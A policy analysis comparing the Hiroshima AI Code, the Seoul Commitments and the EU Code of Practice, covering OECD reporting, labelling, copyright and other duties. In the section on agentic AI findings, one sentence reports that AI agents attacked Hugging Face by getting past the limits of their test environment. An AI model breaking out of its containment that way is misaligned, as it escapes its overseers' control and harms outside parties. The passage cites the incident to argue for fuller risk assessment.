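The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025 because the G7 had asked for a way to monitor how organisations apply the Hiroshima Code. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that had committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 13 reported that year, although Amazon's report appeared only on 31 October, more than six months after the first deadline.

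The first questionnaire had 39 mostly open-ended questions in seven sections. There was no page limit, and the reports varied greatly in length. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists Microsoft's at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. The OECD's rules required organisations to answer every question and report again at least every 12 months.

Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, kept the seven themes but made several changes:

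- Organisations identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers (or more than one of these), and focus on the questions relevant to their role.
- Several questions combine boxes to tick with space for an explanation, which makes it easier to count how many organisations report a practice.
- New questions cover AI agents.
- Organisations can link their answers to the OECD's online catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI.

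The OECD also wanted more small companies to take part, and tested the new version with organisations from seven countries. It now invites organisations to update their reports every year. As in the first round, it does not verify the reports, and organisations are solely responsible for their accuracy.

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. At least 15 of the first 25 organisations had reported again. No French organisation took part in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. The 2026 participants include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean private school.

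The framework has been less successful with the companies that agreed to the Seoul Commitments. Of those 20, only Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have ever submitted a report, and all six have also signed the EU Code. Meta and xAI have never reported, so the framework gives the public no extra information about two of the developers that have accepted least of the EU Code. In May the OECD listed Mistral among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0, but Mistral's report had not appeared by the end of November. Neither had a new one from Amazon, which had made the same pledge.

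### What the reports revealed

The OECD's first analysis, of 20 reports, found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Organisations commonly worked with governments and academics but less often with civil society. Several said that preparing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams, a benefit that does not depend on anyone outside the company reading it.

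*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, was more critical. It reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work in AI or study it, and held interviews. It found most answers too general and hard to verify. Organisations described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. Thirteen reports covered company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and only one concentrated on models, so a reader comparing two companies might be comparing one company's corporate policy with the other's product.

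The lack of detail was partly due to the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. But Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than their resources allowed and relied on links to their own documents. Such links make changes hard to track, because a company can edit the linked page after submitting its report.

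Version 2.0 of the OECD's reporting form does more to make reports comparable than to make them verifiable. Bogen and colleagues had recommended separate guidance for different roles and a mixture of structured and open questions, and the OECD introduced both. They also wanted companies to show which parts of a report an outsider had audited. The new form has a field for the metrics an organisation uses, but according to the OECD's instructions, the field is for naming them. A developer could name a well-known test of hacking ability without revealing that its model had scored 56%.

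The OECD published its first findings from version 2.0 in November and December 2026, based on 31 reports submitted between June and September. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

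The last figure matters most after the incidents of 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so by getting past the limits of their test environment. A test of a model's answers alone would have missed that danger. However, the figures are limited evidence about frontier developers in particular, since they give a company with a few internal research agents the same weight as OpenAI. They are also based on what organisations report, so they may leave out system-level assessments that were carried out but not described, and include some that were done badly.

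Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, because it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a failed safeguard would look worse than one that doesn't disclose one. But without comparisons, a company with good practices gains little from reporting them. Publishing comparable answers without an overall score, as version 2.0 allows, seems a reasonable compromise.

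### Can a Hiroshima report help with EU compliance?

*Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 guest article by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter on the OECD's website, argues that the two systems fit together. It cites a study by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern requirements that EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

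Multiplying the two figures gives 46%, so fewer than half of all the questions align even partly. The overlap is still useful, but the paper mainly describes how a company can use evidence it has prepared for the EU in its Hiroshima report. That does not show that a Hiroshima report makes EU compliance easier.

To see how much would carry over in the other direction, suppose the invented developer has completed its Hiroshima report and now has to write its Model Report. The seven themes of the questionnaire would help to very different degrees:

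| Theme of the Hiroshima report | Use in the Model Report | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | Background on methods | The risks of this model, its scores, how testers drew out its capabilities, and random samples |
| Risk management and information security | A starting point for describing safeguards | The attackers its security should stop, every security measure and the limitations of its safeguards |
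| Transparency reporting | Links to published descriptions of the model | The system prompt and differences between versions, if not already public |
| Governance and incident management | Little, though more useful for the safety framework | How the company decided to proceed with this model |
| Marking AI-generated content | Little or none | Usually nothing |
| Research and investment | Little, unless the research produced a relevant safeguard or test | Evidence that it works on this model |
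| Human and global interests | None | Nothing |

The questionnaire has no real equivalent to the most important parts of a Model Report, including the detailed argument that the specific model's risks are acceptable, the safety margins, the conditions under which the argument would fail and the plans for the next six months. A company could answer well on every Hiroshima theme and still be unable to show that its new model was safe enough to release.

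The OECD publishes each report in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential, proprietary or otherwise sensitive information. The Model Report has to include such information because the AI Office needs it to judge the risks. Even where both documents cover the same subject, the public answer will therefore usually be too general for the AI Office. A developer can, however, shorten the detailed confidential report for publication.

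The influence also seems to run mainly from the EU to the Hiroshima reports. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as a basis for their approach to governance. This suggests that many had done some of the work for European rules before they answered the OECD.

Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that different national definitions of risk and transparency cause compliance problems. The common vocabulary of a shared questionnaire could reduce these problems, and a business customer in Japan might accept a Hiroshima report instead of sending its own questionnaire. But the invented developer would still have to give the AI Office every part of the Model Report.

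The developer would save the most work by writing the Model Report first and then taking its Hiroshima answers from the parts it can publish. But only reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will inform the OECD's next full analysis, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, and the Model Report isn't due until March. The OECD accepts submissions at any time, so the developer could file a general report in January and revise it after the launch, or wait until March and miss the analysis.

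## Duties found in only one or two of the documents

The Hiroshima Code is the broadest of the three texts. Its later actions cover labelling AI-generated content, research, the world's "greatest challenges", technical standards, personal data and intellectual property. The Seoul Commitments mention some of these subjects briefly and omit others. The EU Code gives one of them a full chapter and leaves several to other laws, but it also adds duties found in neither earlier text.

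### Labelling AI-generated content

Under Hiroshima action 7, organisations should develop watermarks or other ways for users to identify AI-generated content, "where technically feasible". The data attached to the content should identify the service or model that made it, but need not identify the user. Organisations should also try to offer a tool that lets people check whether content came from their system.

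The Seoul companies affirm a similar labeling practice in their preamble, but only for "audio or visual content", a limit they copied from the White House text. A company whose model produces only text therefore has nothing to label under the Seoul commitments, whereas the Hiroshima Code also covers text.

The EU Code contains no labelling duty. Its Safety and Security chapter mentions watermarks only as a technique for monitoring how people use a model. The EU's labelling duties are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. White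 & Case notes that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

A separate code helps companies comply with Article 50. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, independent experts completed it on 10 June 2026, and it adds no obligations to those in the Act. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that its signatories promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, provide a detection tool whose results ordinary people can understand, and test both before launch.

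The Commission and the AI Board have judged this code adequate. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, 103 of them for the section on providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Seven of the 20 Seoul companies signed that section: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, IBM and xAI are not on the list. A provider that has not signed must show that its own measures are adequate, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will assess those measures individually.

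Meta signed the transparency code, although it had refused to sign the general-purpose Code. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the decision as a continuation of the labelling that Meta announced in February 2024. Meta was probably also more willing to sign because the transparency code keeps to the Act's requirements, whereas it had objected that the general-purpose Code went beyond them.

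If the invented developer launches its own chatbot in the EU on 1 March 2027, it must mark the chatbot's output from the first day. If it only sells access to the model, the duty falls on the customers who build AI systems with it. They may still need the developer's help, because some text watermarks influence which words the model generates. Model providers can sign the labelling code for this reason, even though Article 50 does not apply to them directly.

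### Research, global challenges and standards

Under Hiroshima action 8, organisations "commit to" conducting and investing in research on AI safety, security and trustworthiness. The G7's priorities include protecting children, avoiding bias and safeguarding intellectual property. Organisations also commit to managing AI's environmental and climate impacts.

The Seoul preamble reduces this to a promise to prioritise research on societal risks. Paragraph V, in the text held by AGORA, adds a commitment that the Hiroshima Code lacks, to "continually invest" in companies' ability to assess risks, define thresholds and make safeguards effective. If the invented developer pays for a study of bias in recruitment software, the study counts towards Hiroshima and the Seoul preamble, but not towards paragraph V unless the company treats that bias as a severe risk. Better tests for hacking ability would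 count towards Hiroshima and paragraph V.

The EU Code has no general commitment to fund or conduct research. Under recital (f), the safety chapter should encourage companies to advance the state of the art, for instance by reducing biosecurity risks without making a model less useful for medicine. Signatories must keep up with research because their evaluations have to be state of the art, but they can use methods others have developed. The transparency chapter's documentation form covers a model's energy use, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, but recording energy use does not oblige a company to reduce it.

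Under Action 9 of the Hiroshima Code, organisations should prioritise AI that helps with problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education, and should work with civil society to choose the problems. The Seoul Commitments keep one phrase of this but omit the examples and the consultation. A company could probably satisfy that phrase with a single example, such as a hospital that uses its model. The EU Code has no equivalent.

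Action 9 also covers digital literacy for the public, including students and workers. The nearest EU duty, in Article 4 of the AI Act, concerns a company's own staff and others who operate AI systems on its behalf, so a free course for schoolteachers would fit action 9 but not Article 4. In July 2026 the AI Omnibus weakened the Article 4 duty from ensuring a sufficient level of AI literacy to taking measures to support it.

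On technical standards, the Seoul text is narrower than the Hiroshima Code but firmer. Under action 10 of the Hiroshima Code, organisations "are encouraged to" contribute to international standards on subjects from watermarking to public reporting. Under paragraph V of the Seoul text, companies "will contribute to and take into account" standards, but only those on identifying, assessing and mitigating risk. Sending an engineer to a committee on AI testing would therefore help a developer meet both texts, while sending one to a watermarking committee would help only with the Hiroshima Code.

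Signatories of the EU safety chapter recognise that they may be able to rely on international standards, and they explain in the Model Report how far their security follows those standards, but they do not promise to help write them. Standards still matter more in the EU than under the other two texts, because a harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code.

### Personal data and copyright

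Hiroshima action 11 covers the data that goes into a model. The code encourages organisations to manage data quality so as to limit harmful bias, and to respect privacy and intellectual property. Possible measures include testing that a system does not divulge sensitive data. The action uses "should" only for complying with applicable law, which organisations must do anyway.

The Seoul companies promised nothing about other people's data or creative work, though the text does protect their own property.

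In the EU, personal data falls mainly under the GDPR. The EU Code has no chapter on it, although privacy is among the risks that signatories consider. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when White & Case wrote about them in July 2026. The EU Code covers data quality in its documentation form, where developers record how they selected their training data and what they did about bias. They only have to describe these efforts, whereas the Hiroshima Code encourages organisations to reduce bias in the data.

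Copyright has its own chapter. EU law normally requires permission to copy a protected work, but a 2019 directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not reserved the right, which people usually call opting out. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, model providers need a policy for complying with copyright law and, in particular, for respecting opt-outs. The chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, sets out five measures:

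| Measure | What signatories promise | Example for the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | Put the copyright policy in one document and make people responsible for it | Appoints a lawyer to oversee the policy; publishing a summary is optional |
| 1.2 Lawful access | Do not get around paywalls, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial-scale infringers | Removes known pirate libraries from its crawler's list |
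| 1.3 Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and other accepted machine-readable opt-outs | Skips a newspaper archive that excludes its crawler |
| 1.4 Outputs | Use proportionate safeguards against infringing copies of training content, and prohibit infringing uses | Tests whether the model will recite chapters of a novel |
| 1.5 Complaints | Provide a contact point and act on complaints within a reasonable time | Investigates a photographer's complaint |

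Measures 1.2 and 1.3 of the EU code's copyright chapter apply to crawlers that a signatory uses or has others use on its behalf. A developer that buys a ready-made dataset from a company that ignored a newspaper's robots.txt file has not clearly broken either measure. The developer may still have broken copyright law, which the chapter expressly leaves intact. Signatories also do not promise to delete pages they collected before a website opted out.

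The public training summary helps rightsholders find out what happened to their work. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it should name the crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10% of the domains that the provider scraped. A provider that scraped two million domains would list 200,000, and a village newspaper's might not be among them. The newspaper could ask the provider directly, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer such requests.

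Companies and rightsholders still disagree about which opt-outs count besides robots.txt. Under Measure 1.3, signatories will follow other protocols if a standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are widely used and stakeholders have "generally agreed" on them in discussions at EU level. *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a blog of the trade association CCIA, reports that a first workshop in June ended in disagreement and that the Commission delayed the second. CCIA's blog objects that metadata attached to individual files is easily altered and often lost, and favours waiting for an international standard. The technical point is fair, but waiting hurts photographers whose pictures appear on other people's websites, because they cannot edit those sites' robots.txt files. The Commission is also studying a central register that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints.

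The Court of Justice may soon clarify the exception. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian court asked it about a chatbot's use of news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November, Szpunar (2026) considers that training a language model involves reproducing works, but that this doesn't conflict with their normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice rightsholders. This suggests he would let developers rely on the exception, which would make opt-outs, and so Measure 1.3, very important. However, his opinion does not bind the Court, and he regards the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible, so the Court may not answer them.

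The law could also change. The Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive, and its consultation on copyright and AI closed on the day of Szpunar's opinion, according to *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

### Whistleblowers, small firms and technical advances

Only the EU Code mentions whistleblowers. Measure 8.3 lists seven signs of a healthy risk culture, including that the company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and that it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. Neither practice is compulsory, but a company that dismissed an employee for going to the AI Office would struggle to argue that its risk culture was healthy.

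If an engineer at the invented developer tells the AI Office that the company chose its safety margin to fit the launch date, the example in Measure 8.3 covers the engineer even if the company broke no rule, because the information only has to concern systemic risk. Protection is less certain for an engineer who goes to a newspaper. The example refers to "publishing or providing information" and then adds "to competent authorities", and it is unclear whether those last words also apply to publishing.

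Article 87 of the AI Act extends the binding protections of the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. Signatories recognise in recital (d) that Measure 8.3 does not affect their duties under the directive.

The EU Code is also the only one of the three texts that makes allowance for a company's size. It accepts shorter Model Reports and simpler governance from small and medium-sized firms and from small mid-caps, the next size up. Under the copyright chapter, proportionate measures should reflect a provider's size. In their training summaries, small and medium-sized firms list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

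The EU Code's concessions to small firms mostly reduce paperwork. These firms get no extra days to report an incident and must still assess every systemic risk. This makes sense, because a company's small size doesn't make its model less dangerous. Under the Hiroshima Code, effort should match the risk regardless of company size, and the Seoul Commitments contain no concession for smaller firms.

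The third addition, Measure 7.5, requires the Model Report to cover developments that could change the risks from AI more widely. The Code's examples include scaling laws (regular relationships between, say, computing power and performance) that suggest new ways to improve models, and techniques that make it easier to train a model across many separate locations.

Suppose the invented developer's researchers find a way to train large models on thousands of scattered, rented computers. The technique would not make the developer's own model more dangerous, so its cyber and CBRN tests would not reveal the new risk. But groups without a data centre could train powerful models, and authorities would find it harder to notice them. The AI Office would learn of the technique from the Model Report and have to keep it confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Neither of the other texts clearly requires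 the developer to share the discovery, and under Hiroshima action 4 it could cite the G7's instruction to safeguard intellectual property.

Because Measure 7.5 places this information in the Model Report, a developer that makes such a discovery while working on a purely internal model might not have to report the discovery until it next launches or updates a model in the EU.

### Why the texts differ

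The Hiroshima Code includes global challenges because the G7 intended it to "help seize the benefits" of AI as well as address its risks, as the preamble states. The G7 also called on organisations to follow the Code's actions while governments developed more detailed rules. Because the Code was a temporary guide for countries with different laws, it had reason to touch on many subjects without settling any of them.

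The Seoul text had a narrower purpose, which the UK government described in terms of published safety frameworks. The leaders of ten countries and the EU addressed wider aims in a separate declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The EU Code was the most constrained of the three documents because it had to cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. It has a copyright chapter because Article 53 includes copyright, while labelling falls under Article 50 and has a separate code. The relief for small firms also has a legal basis, since recital (h) cites Article 56(5).

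The companies did not explain why they left copyright and personal data out of the Seoul Commitments. They may have wanted to avoid promises about training data that people could use against them in court. A simpler explanation is that the White House text they copied had no separate commitment on either subject. The EU Code has no duty to address global challenges, probably because Article 55 is about risks and a regulator could hardly fine a company for not trying to solve such problems.

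### Severe risks and present harms

A text about severe risks can overlook people AI is already harming. During the summit, The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that critics, rights activists and governments had warned about deepfakes of politicians and fake news stories that manipulate voters. The Seoul companies addressed deepfakes only through the phrase on labelling, and left each company to judge what to do about discrimination.

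The Seoul text could be specific because its scope was narrow. Its promise on thresholds is more definite than anything in the Hiroshima Code, and the G7 might not have agreed on anything similar for all 11 of the Code's actions. A company can also follow both texts, so the Seoul text's focus on severe risks need not leave other harms unaddressed.

This defence works better in the EU, where people can rely on other laws, than in countries with few rules on AI. It also does not excuse the weakness of the Seoul preamble, because the public reporting promised in paragraph VII does not cover the preamble's promises on labelling, societal research and global challenges. The companies could have kept their focus on severe risks and still agreed to publish a short account of what they do about the rest.

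### Additions and omissions

The Hiroshima Code is the table's starting point because it is the oldest of the three. The last two columns show how the later texts differ from it.

| Subject | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | All types, where feasible | Weakened: audio and visual content only | Left to Article 50 of the AI Act and a separate code |
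| Safety research | Broad commitment | Weakened to societal risks, but with a new promise to invest in managing severe risks | Weakened to a recital |
| Global challenges | A full action | Weakened to a phrase | Dropped |
| Digital literacy for the public | Included | Dropped | Dropped; the AI Act covers staff and others who operate AI systems for a company |
| Technical standards | Encouraged on many subjects | Narrower but firmer: risk only | Weakened: companies may rely on standards |
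| Quality of training data | Encouraged | Dropped | Changed into a duty to document |
| Personal data | Encouraged | Dropped | Left mainly to the GDPR |
| Copyright | Encouraged | Dropped | Strengthened: a full chapter |
| Thresholds for severe risks | Absent | Added | Added, as measurable risk tiers |
| Incident deadlines | Absent | Absent | Added |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | Absent | Added as examples; binding rules are in other EU law |
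| Relief for small firms | Absent | Absent | Added |
| Reports on technical advances that change the risks | No specific duty | No specific duty | Added |
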